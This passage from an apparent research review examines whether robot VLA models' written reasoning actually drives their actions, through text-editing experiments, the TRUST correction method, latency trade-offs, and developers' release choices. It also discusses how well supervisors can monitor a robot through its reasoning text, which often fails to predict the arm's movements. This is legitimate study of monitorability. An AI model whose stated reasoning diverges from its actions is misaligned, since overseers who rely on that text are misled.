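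In the paper's own placeholder tests under the changed joint limits, removing the written reasoning lowered the success rate from 64.8% to 60.5% before reinforcement learning and from 72.6% to 68.8% after it, a drop of about 4 points in both cases. Reinforcement learning helped the robot cope with the new limits, but these results don't show that it made the robot depend more on the text.

### Restoring the right text under a wrong instruction

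*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks all take place in the same scene with the same objects. The first image doesn't show whether the robot should, for example, turn on the stove, open a drawer or put the wine bottle on the rack, so the influence of language is easy to see.

The team altered the instruction, the reasoning text or both by replacing the names of objects with others from a list of 29. For example, "put the bowl on the stove" might become "put the milk on the microwave". They ran 600 simulated episodes under each of four conditions and always scored the robot on the original task:

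| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Correct text inserted | 59.3% |

With a wrong instruction, the robot almost always failed. When the team kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text that the model would have written from the correct instruction, success rose by 47.8 points (95% confidence interval: 32 to 64), with gains on all ten tasks. The robot couldn't have identified the task from the images, so this is strong evidence that the text can determine what the arm does.

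The recovery was incomplete, however. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before running the decisive condition that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points. The arm still seems to respond directly to the instruction, which is possible in DeepThinkVLA but not in π0.5, where the subtask replaces the instruction. Two contradictory texts may also reduce success more than either would alone.

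Results also varied widely between tasks. Correct text raised success from 3% to 90% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10% at putting the wine bottle on the rack.

Part of the recovery may come from removing the wrong text rather than supplying the right text. An instruction such as "turn on the milk" still contains "turn on", and the stove is the only object in the scene that the robot has a task to turn on. With no reasoning text, the robot might therefore sometimes have turned on the stove anyway. Trinh and colleagues list a run with a wrong instruction and empty reasoning text among the controls still to do.

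Another possible influence is that the inserted text had duplicated markers around it, which doesn't happen in normal operation. Nobody has measured how this affects success. It could change the size of the recovery, but the duplicated markers carry no information about which task to do, so they can't explain why the robot went back to the right task.

### Object names mattered more than directions or order

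In earlier runs on all 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites, Trinh and colleagues tried several other alterations while leaving the instruction correct. Replacing object names in the text lowered success by 8.3 points on average. Four other changes moved the average by less than 4 points:

- shuffling the sentences
- reversing direction words, such as "left" and "right" or "open" and "close"
- replacing half the tokens with random ones
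- having a large language model write a plausible but wrong plan.

Adding meaningless filler also made little difference, although the paper's versions disagree on whether it replaced the text or followed it.

The plausible wrong plan did surprisingly little harm, lowering success by 0.5 points, even though the language model was told to name the wrong objects and directions. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the model left many of the original object references in place to keep the plan plausible. Random tokens did more harm once they replaced all the original tokens, lowering success on LIBERO-Goal by 16.5 points. When half the original tokens remain, some mentions of the right object probably do too.

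The loss from replacing object names also depended on how much the scene gives away:

| LIBERO suite | What the robot needs language for | Loss from wrong object names in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choosing among ten tasks in one scene | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Choosing between two identical bowls | 6.2 points |
| Long | Very little, since almost every scene has only one task | 4.7 points |
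| Object | Naming the item for the basket, though each scene has only one task | 3.2 points |

A lower success rate could mean that the robot went for the wrongly named object or just that it became clumsier. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes of turning on the stove in which the text named another object instead of the stove. In three of them, the named object wasn't in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five episodes of one task are only weak evidence, but they are consistent with the robot following the text when the named object is present.

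### More accurate text with the same success rate

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether a robot does better when a program detects and corrects errors in its reasoning. They distinguish correctability from actionability. Correctability is whether unreliable reasoning can be detected and improved while the model is writing it. Actionability is whether the improvement changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. A model's reasoning can be correctable without being actionable.

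Their method, TRUST, adds a second model that looks at the same images and the unfinished text and predicts whether the text will turn out to be correct. When the prediction falls below a threshold, TRUST adjusts the choice of the next token. For each of the ten likeliest tokens w,

new probability of w ∝ p(w) × exp(β × (g(w) − ḡ))

where p(w) is the robot model's own probability and g(w) is the second model's score for how likely the text is to end up correct if it continues with w. The average score of the ten tokens is ḡ, and β sets the strength of the correction. The robot model's weights stay the same, so any change in its behaviour must start with the text.

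To train and test the second model, the team had Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, judge which texts were correct. Claude marked a text correct only if the images supported the text's claims and the proposed behaviour suited the scene.

On DeepThinkVLA, TRUST raised the accuracy of claims about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the accuracy of choices of the next action from 68.8% to 85.9%. The accuracy of claims about positions and object identity barely changed, but claims about identity were already 94% correct.

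Correction with TRUST didn't improve the robot's success rate, which was 78.86% without correction and 78.26% with it over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus. TRUST turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These counts give a margin of error of about 1.6 points for the difference, so a true benefit of more than about 1 point is unlikely. The robot had room to improve, since it failed in about a fifth of the episodes without correction.

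Karnik and colleagues then replaced the text outright in 100 episodes:

| Text supplied before the action | Success |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% |
| Correct text | 89% |
| Claims about holding an object reversed | 87% |
| Object identities changed | 87% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

Replacing the model's own text with any of the other versions did not change the robot's results by more than chance could explain. The robot did no worse when the text told it to release an object it should grasp, and it did no better with correct text than with gibberish. A test of 100 episodes could miss an effect of several points, but not a drop as large as the one Trinh and colleagues produced with a wrong instruction.

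The text did have some influence on the movements. Between 19% and 27% of the gripper commands after an edit differed from those in the original run. Some of these differences probably come from timing, because the gripper closes at different moments once two runs diverge. But the changes didn't match the new text. Reversing the intended action altered fewer gripper commands than gibberish did.

The team also compared what the model wrote about grasping and releasing with what the fingers did during the next ten movements. The fingers moved in the stated direction 9% of the time, in the opposite direction 15% of the time, and by no more than 2 millimetres in the remaining 76%. Those 76% may still be consistent with the text, because a robot picking up a bowl may take several chunks to reach it before closing its fingers. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the text. When the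 model wrote that it would release something, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

With TRUST, movements in the stated direction rose from 9% to 14%, and opposite movements fell from 15% to 10%. The arm may have followed the text more closely, or the text may have become a better description of what the arm was going to do anyway. The fingers moved about equally often with and without correction, and the robot did not complete more tasks with it.

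### Corrections that changed how a car drove

The same method had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model from NVIDIA. The model writes a short sentence about what the car should do and why, such as stopping for a stop sign, and then predicts the car's path. In one example, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When researchers replaced this with a sentence about stopping for the arrow, the model predicted that the car would slow towards a stop.

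Across 730 texts, TRUST raised the share that the judge marked correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. On a sample of 100 scenes, a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, marked a smaller share correct, but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

Karnik and colleagues then had the model drive through 888 simulated clips. On the 300 hardest, the number of clips with a collision fell from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%), a relative reduction of 30.4%.

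The result is weaker across the full set, where the number of clips with a collision fell from 144 to 136, a difference that could be chance. Subtracting the hard clips shows that the number rose slightly on the other 588, from 98 to 104. The team defined the hard clips as those in which the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. If the simulation varies from run to run, some of these clips would have gone better on a second attempt even without the correction.

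A comparison method let the model write four complete texts and used the one that the second model rated highest. On the same hard clips, the method also brought the car closer to the recorded route, but the collision rate stayed at 15.33%. Selecting the clips after a bad first run therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the fall in collisions with TRUST.

Choosing the best of four texts raised correctness to 85.9% but did not reduce collisions overall, which also weakens the link between correct text and safety. TRUST may have helped partly by making the model more cautious. On the hard clips, sentences about braking more than doubled, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. More sentences about braking would help in many dangerous situations even if some were unnecessary. Adding the same number of braking sentences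 at random moments could test this explanation.

TRUST changed only the text the model wrote, and the car slowed down more when that text said more about slowing down. This is better evidence that behaviour follows the text than any of the team's results with DeepThinkVLA.

### Why the two studies of DeepThinkVLA differ

Trinh and colleagues got their largest effect when the instruction was wrong and only the inserted text named the right task. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, and most of their successful corrections concerned whether the robot was holding something and what it should do next, both of which the cameras usually show.

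One interpretation is that DeepThinkVLA's text matters when nothing else identifies the goal, but has little effect when the images already determine the movement. This would explain why removing the text hurt performance so little in tests by the developers and by Karnik and colleagues, since the instruction still named the goal. It would also explain why wrong object names hurt performance most on LIBERO-Goal, and why reversing "left" and "right" had almost no effect.

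In the test by Trinh and colleagues, wrong object names lowered success by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct, so the text can also interfere when the instruction supplies the same information. But when Karnik and colleagues changed the object identities, success rose by 1 point, with a confidence interval from −5 to +7, which excludes the average loss of 8.3 points that Trinh and colleagues measured. Karnik and colleagues' 100 episodes may have included few tasks like those in LIBERO-Goal, or their replacement names may have been less misleading. The two groups may also have tested different versions of the model, since Karnik and colleagues specify the one trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues specify only the released model.

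This interpretation fits Alpamayo 1.5 less well, because changing the sentence changed the predicted path even though the cameras showed the yellow arrow. Perhaps the written reasoning matters when the part of the model that produces the movement has not learned to use that information from the images. DeepThinkVLA was trained many times on the same LIBERO tasks, so it may no longer need a written description of the scene. Roads are more varied, so Alpamayo 1.5 may still need one.

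A single experiment could test much of this. Researchers would take one version of DeepThinkVLA and make the same edits to its written reasoning in all four suites: wrong object names, reversed claims about holding an object, gibberish and no text. They would run each edit with and without the instruction. If the interpretation is right, removing the text should do little harm when the instruction is present and a lot when it is missing, especially on LIBERO-Goal. To test the other half of the interpretation, they would block the cameras' view of the gripper, which should make claims about holding an object start to affect the robot's movement.

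### What this means for someone checking the text

Suppose DeepThinkVLA writes that it is holding a moka pot and will now put it on the stove, but its gripper is empty. A person or program checks the sentence against the camera image and corrects it. The correction makes the text accurate and adds a delay, but going by the results on LIBERO-Plus, it does not make the robot more likely to complete the task.

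The checker can still stop the robot even if the arm doesn't follow the text, but the text has to predict what the arm will do, and DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping and releasing predicted this poorly. Stopping whenever the text is wrong would also interrupt many successful runs. The judge marked 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's texts as incorrect, yet the robot completed about 79% of its tasks. The mismatch is large, although text in ordinary scenes is probably wrong less often, because the team had chosen scenes where the model contradicted itself when asked several times.

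In an audit of 1,000 texts that the model wrote while acting, *DeepThinkVLA* reports that 99.9% mentioned an object in the task or scene and 99.9% contained a verb for a step such as grasping or placing. These checks cannot replace either test, because a text can pass both checks and still be false or have no effect on the arm.

The checker's control also depends on what the sentence is about. On LIBERO-Goal, changing the named object in DeepThinkVLA's text could redirect the arm, so correcting a wrong target might work, but correcting "left" to "right" probably would not. Where corrections work, the arm can also follow a mistake in the text to the wrong object, as the cream cheese episodes suggest. A developer who wants people to supervise a robot through its text would therefore need to test each kind of correction on the robot's own tasks and count how often the arm does what the new text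 describes.

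## What run-time reasoning costs in delay and computation

Writing out its reasoning before it acts slows a robot down. On the same graphics card, ECoT took two to three seconds to choose each movement, while a model of the same architecture without reasoning chose three or four movements every second. Researchers have since removed much of this delay, mostly by letting the robot act on text it wrote earlier. But the text a supervisor reads may then describe a scene that has already changed.

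### How the delay adds up

Before a model can send a command, it has to process the camera images, write its text and generate the action. The delay is roughly

T ≈ image processing + (tokens written × time per token) + action generation

When the reasoning text is long, the middle term dominates. A network can process all parts of an image at once, but it must generate tokens one at a time because each token is part of the input for the next.

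If a model takes 20 milliseconds to generate each token, a 20-token subtask description takes 0.4 seconds and a 200-token reasoning trace takes 4 seconds, not counting the time for images and actions. How much this slows the robot depends on how often the model writes such text and whether the robot can move in the meantime.

Action chunks let a model prepare its next movements while the robot carries out the current ones. If a chunk covers one second of movement, the robot doesn't have to stop as long as the model prepares the next chunk in less than a second. If preparation takes longer, the robot must wait or the model must generate the next movements from older reasoning text. A model that outputs one movement at a time, as ECoT did on the WidowX arm, has almost no time to prepare the next movement while the robot is moving.

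The table applies the invented figures to a task that needs one minute of movement, in one-second chunks:

| Text | How often the robot rewrites it | Total time if it stops to write | Total time if it writes while moving | Age of the image behind the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token subtask | Every chunk | 84 s | 60 s | 0.4–1.4 s |
| 20-token subtask | Every five chunks | 65 s | 60 s | 0.4–5.4 s |
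| 200-token trace | Every chunk | 300 s | 240 s | 4–5 s |
| 200-token trace | Every five chunks | 108 s | 60 s | 4–9 s |

The ages are for a robot that writes text while it moves. They cover the period from the arm's first movement based on a text to its last, excluding any wait for the next text. The last row also applies only if the hardware can write text and produce new chunks at the same time.

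With the 200-token trace and a refresh every five chunks, the arm never stops, but it acts on a description that is four to nine seconds old. If somebody slides a cup across the table at 10 centimetres a second, the position in the description is off by 40 centimetres when the arm first uses it. A plan to put the cup in the sink would still be correct. Delay therefore harms positions and movement descriptions most, but movement descriptions and paths were the only fields that helped on their own in the ERVLA experiments.

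If a person has to approve the text, their reading time adds to the delay. People read roughly four words a second, so a 20-token subtask takes about four seconds to read and a 200-token trace takes more than half a minute. A person could barely keep up with a subtask that changes every five seconds, and only a program could check a long trace before every action chunk.

### Measured speeds

Chen and colleagues ran ECoT at 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second (Hz) on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. Models of the same architecture without reasoning reached 3 to 4 Hz on that card. On an H100, a far more expensive data-centre chip, ECoT reached 1 to 1.2 Hz after the team compiled it to use 8-bit numbers.

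Models that act without text are reported to be about three times faster than ECoT, but that figure compares compiled ECoT on an H100 with the faster models on a 4090. When both run on a 4090, the models that act without text are 6 to 13 times faster.

*Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECoT took 5.0 seconds per step on a 4090. This is slower than the range Chen and colleagues give for the same card, so the software and the length of the text must also affect the delay. If the model wrote the 350 tokens per step that Zawalski and colleagues reported, each token took about 14 milliseconds, close to the 20 assumed above.

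Correcting the text takes even longer. When Karnik and colleagues used the TRUST correction method, each step took 2.3 seconds for the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 on an H100, and 4.4 seconds for DeepThinkVLA on an A100, an older data-centre chip. Both times include running the second model that judges the text. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 32 metres in 2.3 seconds. In about the time TRUST took to correct one text, DeepThinkVLA could write 32 complete texts and have the second model pick the best.

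A program that only checks the text should need less computation than TRUST, because it scores only the tokens the robot writes and not the ten candidates TRUST compares for each correction.

Slow answers can also be wrong by the time they arrive. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a test in which models watch recordings of robots and judge whether a task has succeeded. The models have unlimited time in the offline version, but in the real-time version they receive five images a second, and the score for each image uses the latest answer available at that moment. A model that needs two seconds to answer is therefore at least ten images behind. If the robot drops a cup, the model's latest answer may still be based on images of the cup in its hand. Google DeepMind found that many models took so long to answer that their judgements quickly became irrelevant.

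### Rewriting only part of the text

Much of what an ECoT model writes is the same from one step to the next. In 1,110 recordings from BridgeData V2, Duan and colleagues found that on average only 8.4% of the plan changed between steps. They used this to speed up ECoT, and compared six versions on one RTX 4090 with 100 trials in each of the four LIBERO suites:

| Version | Time per step | Average success |
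|---|---|---|
| Original ECoT | 5.0 s | 70.3% |
| High-level text rewritten every five steps | 3.5 s | 66.5% |
| High-level text written in the background | 3.7 s | 71.0% |
| Network weights stored with fewer bits | 2.2 s | 75.3% |
| Fast ECoT, all parts written in parallel | 2.2 s | 80.0% |
| Fast ECoT, with text also written in the background | 0.7 s | 77.5% |

Rewriting the high-level text only every five steps cut the delay by just 30%, because the model still had to describe the objects and the next movement at every step. The list of objects is one of the longest parts of the text, sometimes more than 120 tokens. Success fell by 3.8 points, which is within the margin of error of about 6 points.

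The saving is larger if the model writes only a short subtask and reuses it for several action chunks, as π0.5 does. A supervisor can still read the text in both designs, but the plan may be several steps old.

Storing the weights with fewer bits saved as much time as generating text in parallel, without changing the reasoning procedure. Engineers could combine this with any of the other remedies, so part of the delay in research prototypes probably comes from unoptimised software.

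### Writing in parallel and in the background

Fast ECoT splits the text into parts, such as the plan, the subtask and the object positions, and generates them all at once. Each part normally depends on the parts before it, so the model fills in the versions it wrote at the previous step. It generates the action at the same time and in the same way. With c(t) for the text at step t, original ECoT computes

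π(a(t) | o(t), ℓ, c(t))

while Fast ECoT computes

π(a(t) | o(t), ℓ, c(t − 1))

The delay now depends mainly on the longest part instead of the sum of all parts. This works because a GPU generating a single token spends much of its time loading the network's weights from memory, and it can use the same weights for several texts at once. Total computation doesn't fall, since the model still generates every part at every step.

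Success rose by almost 10 points, more than chance would explain. Most of the gain came from LIBERO-Long, where success rose from 45% to 69%. Duan and colleagues suggest that carrying over the earlier text reduces inconsistencies between steps. The text may also give the model a record of what it was doing, as in the block-arranging experiments by Wu and colleagues.

In the background version, the model sends each action as soon as it is ready and updates the text whenever it can. On a real Franka arm, this version took 0.7 seconds per step, compared with 5.6 for the original ECoT, and succeeded in 70% of trials. The delay had a standard deviation of about half a second, so some steps took well over a second.

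Success on LIBERO-Object was 75% with background writing and 83% without it. Duan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to object positions that lag behind the action. This is plausible, but with 100 trials per version, the difference could be due to chance.

All the text remains readable in Fast ECoT, but the text shown beside an action is no longer the text that action used. In the parallel version, a sentence affects the arm only at the next step, which could help a supervisor by leaving about two seconds to intervene. When the text is written in the background, the delay varies, so an investigator reading the log afterwards would need to know which text each action used.

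### A slow planner beside a fast controller

Developers can also give planning and control to separate models, as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind did. The planner writes a short command every so often, and the VLA carries out the latest one without waiting for the next. The planner can run on a remote server, so the robot needs only enough onboard computing power for the VLA.

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) compares its own model with a baseline in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote commands at fixed intervals and a version of π0 trained on such commands moved the arm. On three long tasks (cooking tomato and egg, dipping food in a hotpot and mixing cocktails), this baseline succeeded in 63% of trials, while π0 on its own succeeded in 57%. With 60 trials each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

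The controller didn't have to stop for the planner, but the planner's output sometimes came too late. When an oil bottle slipped from the gripper, the Gemini planner reported the problem only after the arm had reached the pouring position, where recovery was difficult. It also gave instructions the robot couldn't carry out, such as adding green onion when there was none on the table.

A planner adapted to robotics would probably do better, as Google DeepMind found when it replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The design also keeps the planner's text fully readable, and the controller depends on that text for its instructions. But readability doesn't reduce the delay in commands, and a supervisor who sees only the text can't learn about the oil bottle before the planner does.

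### Reasoning only when needed

OneTwoVLA uses one network for both reasoning and acting. Before each chunk, it outputs a marker that starts either reasoning or an action. When it reasons, it describes the scene, lists the plan, summarises what it has done and names the next step. It then uses this text to guide its actions until it writes a new one.

In training, Lin and colleagues marked the moments when the model should reason, such as after finishing a subtask, after a mistake or when a person speaks. The plan for the tomato-and-egg task has four steps, so a run without mistakes needs about five reasoning texts. The robot pauses for two to three seconds for each text, or 10 to 15 seconds in total. On this task, the model took about as long as π0, which generates no text, and less time than the system with the Gemini planner.

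OneTwoVLA succeeded in 87% of trials on the three tasks, 30 percentage points more than π0 and 24 more than the planner system. Both differences are larger than chance would explain. However, π0 was trained on the same demonstrations without the reasoning text, so the 30-point difference includes the effect of training on that text. OneTwoVLA also has a form of memory, because it receives the last text it wrote and the images from that moment as input. π0 receives neither, and it sometimes picked up the beef a second time.

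The text stays readable, and a person has time to read a few texts per task. But the model controls when it writes. If it doesn't detect that a bottle has slipped, it writes nothing, and the supervisor still sees the old sentence about pouring oil. On two of the tasks, it recovered from 8 of 10 errors, so it did detect most of them.

*Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses a separate estimate of task complexity, rather than the VLA itself, to determine whether the robot reasons, so developers can add the method to a model without retraining it. The paper criticizes Fast ECoT as wasteful because it still reasons at every step, even when the task is trivial.

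A model can vary how much reasoning it writes as well as when it writes it. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 uses the fewest thinking tokens when it points at objects, where thinking helps it less, and the most when it answers questions about videos. A robot could save time by reasoning briefly when it only needs to find a handle.

### Latent reasoning

A more radical remedy is to replace the words with internal vectors. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model that writes about 250 tokens before acting, and trains a second model to produce six vectors instead and then predict a path of five points all at once. A separate action network generates the movement from the second model's internal vectors for this path.

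Nobody can label the correct contents of a vector, so Huang and colleagues used a small language model as a translator. The original model writes several texts for the same example, and a reward picks out the best text, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻. Training then lowers

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(τ⁺ | z) / p(τ⁺)) − log(p(τ⁻ | z) / p(τ⁻))])

Here z is the six vectors, p is the probability the translator gives a text, with or without the vectors, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the vectors make the good text more likely and the bad text less likely, so they have to carry information that distinguishes good reasoning from bad.

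Fast-ThinkAct took 0.8 seconds per step, compared with 5.7 for ThinkAct, an earlier model of the same size that writes out its reasoning as text. That is a reduction of 86%. Huang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 89.3%, but they got that figure by comparing their 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter version of ThinkAct. They ran their experiments on A100 chips, so the times aren't directly comparable with those from a 4090.

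On LIBERO, Fast-ThinkAct scored 89.7% and ThinkAct 83.1%. Fast-ThinkAct's teacher, which reasons in text, scored 88.5%, so most of the gain doesn't come from replacing words with vectors. A version trained without either reasoning text or the teacher scored 86.9%. Reasoning in vectors thus matches reasoning in text at a fraction of the delay, but neither adds much on this benchmark.

Shortening the teacher's text didn't work as well as Fast-ThinkAct's six vectors. On three sets of questions about robot tasks and indoor scenes, the teacher averaged 49.8 with its full text, 47.8 after training that penalised length, and 46.3 with only six tokens. Fast-ThinkAct averaged about 53. Six vectors evidently hold more useful information than six text tokens, though these tests don't involve moving a robot arm.

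The translator has no effect on the robot's movement. A developer can leave it running so people can read what the vectors supposedly mean, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. Fast-ThinkAct is therefore not a checkable design in the sense used here, even though it can display sentences.

The five-point path may be more useful to a supervisor, who could draw it on the camera image to see where the gripper is supposed to go. But the points are also computed from the vectors and don't feed into the action network, so changing them wouldn't redirect the arm. Before using the path or the translation as a warning, developers would have to measure how well it predicts what the arm does next.

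Dropping the text completely saves even more time and computation. Reasoning dropout and ERVLA both allow this, so the model generates no words or extra vectors at run time.

### The cost of labels and training

A developer who switches off the text at run time still has to produce the reasoning labels and train the model on them. This work matters when deciding whether to use reasoning supervision at all, but has little bearing on whether the robot should write out its reasoning when it acts.

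Automatic labelling has reduced the work of producing labels, but some of the labels are wrong. For OneTwoVLA, Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to mark where one step ended and the next began, based on 32 images from each demonstration, and to describe the scene at those points. Human reviewers of the tomato-and-egg data judged 81.5% of the marked intervals correct and 83.3% of the descriptions reasonable. OneTwoVLA reasons only at these points, so it needed only a handful of labels per demonstration, whereas ECoT needs one for every time step.

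Teaching the robot to write about mistakes and recover from them took more human work, because someone had to demonstrate the recoveries. Recoveries made up 200 of the 600 hotpot demonstrations and 100 of the 200 tomato-and-egg demonstrations.

Some useful reasoning data can be made without a robot. Lin and colleagues used AI models to invent and draw 16,000 tabletop scenes and to write instructions and reasoning for each. Of 50 examples checked, 40 were entirely correct. In 40 trials per version, adding this data raised the rate of reaching for the right object in unfamiliar places from 8% to 73%.

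Latent reasoning adds only a short delay at run time but requires extensive training. Huang and colleagues trained on about 4 million examples of robot paths and questions, then on roughly 365,000 examples for learning to reason, and then trained the teacher and the faster model together on another 50,000. They used 16 A100 chips. Fast ECoT requires no training beyond that of the ECoT model it speeds up.

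Chen and colleagues note that, of the methods that act without text, reasoning dropout needs the same training resources as ordinary ECoT. Pre-training on reasoning takes more training steps, but each example is shorter and uses less memory. The reasoning labels also don't have to be for the recordings that supply the actions, so a developer could reuse labels from elsewhere.

Checking the text also requires extra training. To train the judges for TRUST, Karnik and colleagues used almost 97,000 labelled texts, about half from driving and half from manipulation, and trained a separate judge for each robot model.

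### Whether success rates count the delay

Most simulated tests pause while the model computes its next command. LIBERO normally advances one step per command, whether the model took a tenth of a second or five seconds to produce it. Karnik and colleagues ended their LIBERO-Plus episodes after a fixed number of simulator steps, such as 300 for the Goal suite, so time spent reasoning apparently didn't count toward the limit.

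For DeepThinkVLA, that limit allows 30 chunks of ten movements, which would last 15 seconds at 20 commands a second. With TRUST, writing and correcting the text takes 4.4 seconds per chunk, which would add 132 seconds. The robot would stand still for about 90% of the time, but its success rate would not reflect this delay.

The world doesn't pause while a real robot reasons, but most tests use objects that stay still, so a slow robot takes longer and may still succeed just as often. Delay lowers the score only when something changes while the model is generating its reasoning, like the slipping oil bottle, or when the test has a time limit. Published success rates therefore probably overstate how well run-time reasoning would work around people, pets or moving objects.

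A robot that skips the reasoning text can also use the time it saves to retry failed tasks. On the real WidowX arm, ECoT succeeded in 77.5% of trials with reasoning text and 60.4% without it. If failed attempts left the scene unchanged and each attempt were independent, at least one of two attempts without the text would succeed 84% of the time. At the measured speeds, those two attempts would take less time than one attempt with the text.

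That calculation favours the faster robot too much, since a model that reaches for the wrong object may do so again, and a robot that breaks a glass can't retry the task. To settle the question for a particular job, developers could give both versions the same amount of time, allow retries, and include some moving objects. They could also report the score with the clock paused, as Google DeepMind did for success detection, to show how much the delay reduces the benefit of reasoning.

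## Whether developers keep readable reasoning as training scales

With each new release, developers can drop reasoning text if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind have each released several robot models since 2024, and both still describe systems that generate readable steps. In both companies' newer systems, a separate planner now writes the main steps, and Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can also act without any.

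### What each release changed

| Release | Date | Who writes readable steps before the robot acts |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | October 2024 | Nobody, unless a separate planner supplies commands |
| π0.5 | April 2025 | The VLA itself |
| π0.7 | April 2026 | A separate high-level policy or a person, with the option of nobody |
| Gemini Robotics | March 2025 | The VLA writes none |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | A separate planner, plus the VLA in its optional thinking mode |
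| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | A separate planner; unclear for the VLA |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Late 2026 | A separate planner; unclear for the VLA |

In February 2025, after π0 and before π0.5, Physical Intelligence published Hi Robot, a system that works through complex tasks step by step. One model wrote short commands and another carried them out. π0.5 did both jobs with a single network. Black and colleagues could combine the jobs because they had trained the network to output text as well as movements. Their main aim was a robot that works in homes it has never seen.

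Over the following year, the company published mostly on speed, reliability and memory. This work included reinforcement learning in π*0.6 and a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. π0.7 builds on that memory system and again divides the work between two models. The company's list of releases has no named π model after π0.7. The newest entry, dated October 13, 2026, is the launch of a service that lets customers adapt and run the company's latest models.

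Google DeepMind started with a VLA that acted directly. Francis (2025), in *DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 1.5*, describes the new model's reasoning steps as a difference from earlier generations. Google DeepMind (2025) said it added them because they help with tasks that require understanding and make the robot's decisions more transparent.

The company's public descriptions of the next generation focus on the planner. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress over tasks lasting several minutes. Parada also writes that the new models let robots "reason through every movement", but doesn't mention whether the VLA still has its optional thinking mode.

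The same uncertainty applies to the latest version. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a robot can explain its approach while it acts, and users can redirect it without technical language. The explanation alone doesn't make the VLA a checkable design, since the action may not depend on it.

There is therefore better evidence that developers keep using planners than that they keep VLAs writing their own reasoning. The division of labour also extends beyond these two companies. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes it as a feature of many humanoid robots.

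### The subtask in π0.7

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters: a 4-billion-parameter vision-language backbone and an action expert of 860 million. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7* (2026), describe a much longer prompt than earlier π models received. Besides the overall task, it can contain a subtask, pictures of the scene as it should look a few seconds later, and labels for the speed and quality of the work. For peeling vegetables, the subtask might be to pick up the peeler, at the highest quality and without mistakes.

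With g for the goal images and m for the labels, which the developers call episode metadata, the difference from π0.5 is

π0.5: π(a | o, s)

π0.7: π(a | o, ℓ, s, g, m)

The arm now receives the instruction ℓ as well as the subtask s. As in Gemini Robotics 1.5, this protects the robot from some planning errors but makes it less certain that the arm will follow the text.

The high-level policy is a version of π0.7 that the developers fine-tuned to write subtasks. Its input includes the camera images, the task and the subtasks it has already written. These earlier subtasks give it the record of past steps that π0.5 lacked, but Ai and colleagues don't test whether having this record stops the robot from repeating itself.

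To make the inputs optional, the developers randomly left them out during training. They included goal images in only 25% of examples and removed the subtask from 30% of those, so 7.5% of all examples had a goal image but no subtask. They explained that an image can often replace the subtask and convey more detail. This is the most direct statement by either company that readable text may be redundant, although a person can also inspect the image that replaces it.

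The team used this option when two UR5e industrial arms folded a shirt, with a prompt that contained the task, goal images and metadata, but no subtask. For taking out the trash, a long task that the training data covered, they gave only the coarse instruction. They don't make clear whether the high-level policy supplied subtasks during those runs.

### Goal images as another readable input

A subtask such as "open the fridge door" leaves open how the gripper should take hold of the handle. A goal image shows it. π0.7 gets these images from a world model, here an image generator with 14 billion parameters that started from BAGEL, a model trained on web images and video. It draws the scene from up to three camera positions as it should look at the end of the subtask:

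g ~ p(g | o, s, m)

The subtask s appears in this formula too, so π0.7 still uses language alongside pictures. A wrong subtask would normally produce a wrong picture, and the arm would then receive the same mistake in both.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with and without goal images at run time. The images helped with unusual requests, such as picking up the fruit on the largest plate, and with folding shirts on the UR5e, a robot for which the team had collected no folding data. The model succeeded in 80% of trials on that folding task, about the same as ten experienced human operators attempting it on that robot for the first time. The images made little difference on short new tasks, such as scooping rice or wiping headphones.

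In one test, the team asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data only showed robots moving it from the fridge to the microwave. The robot needed the goal images as well as language to do well. In another test, the team asked it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the opposite of what the training data usually showed. π0.7 followed this instruction much better than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

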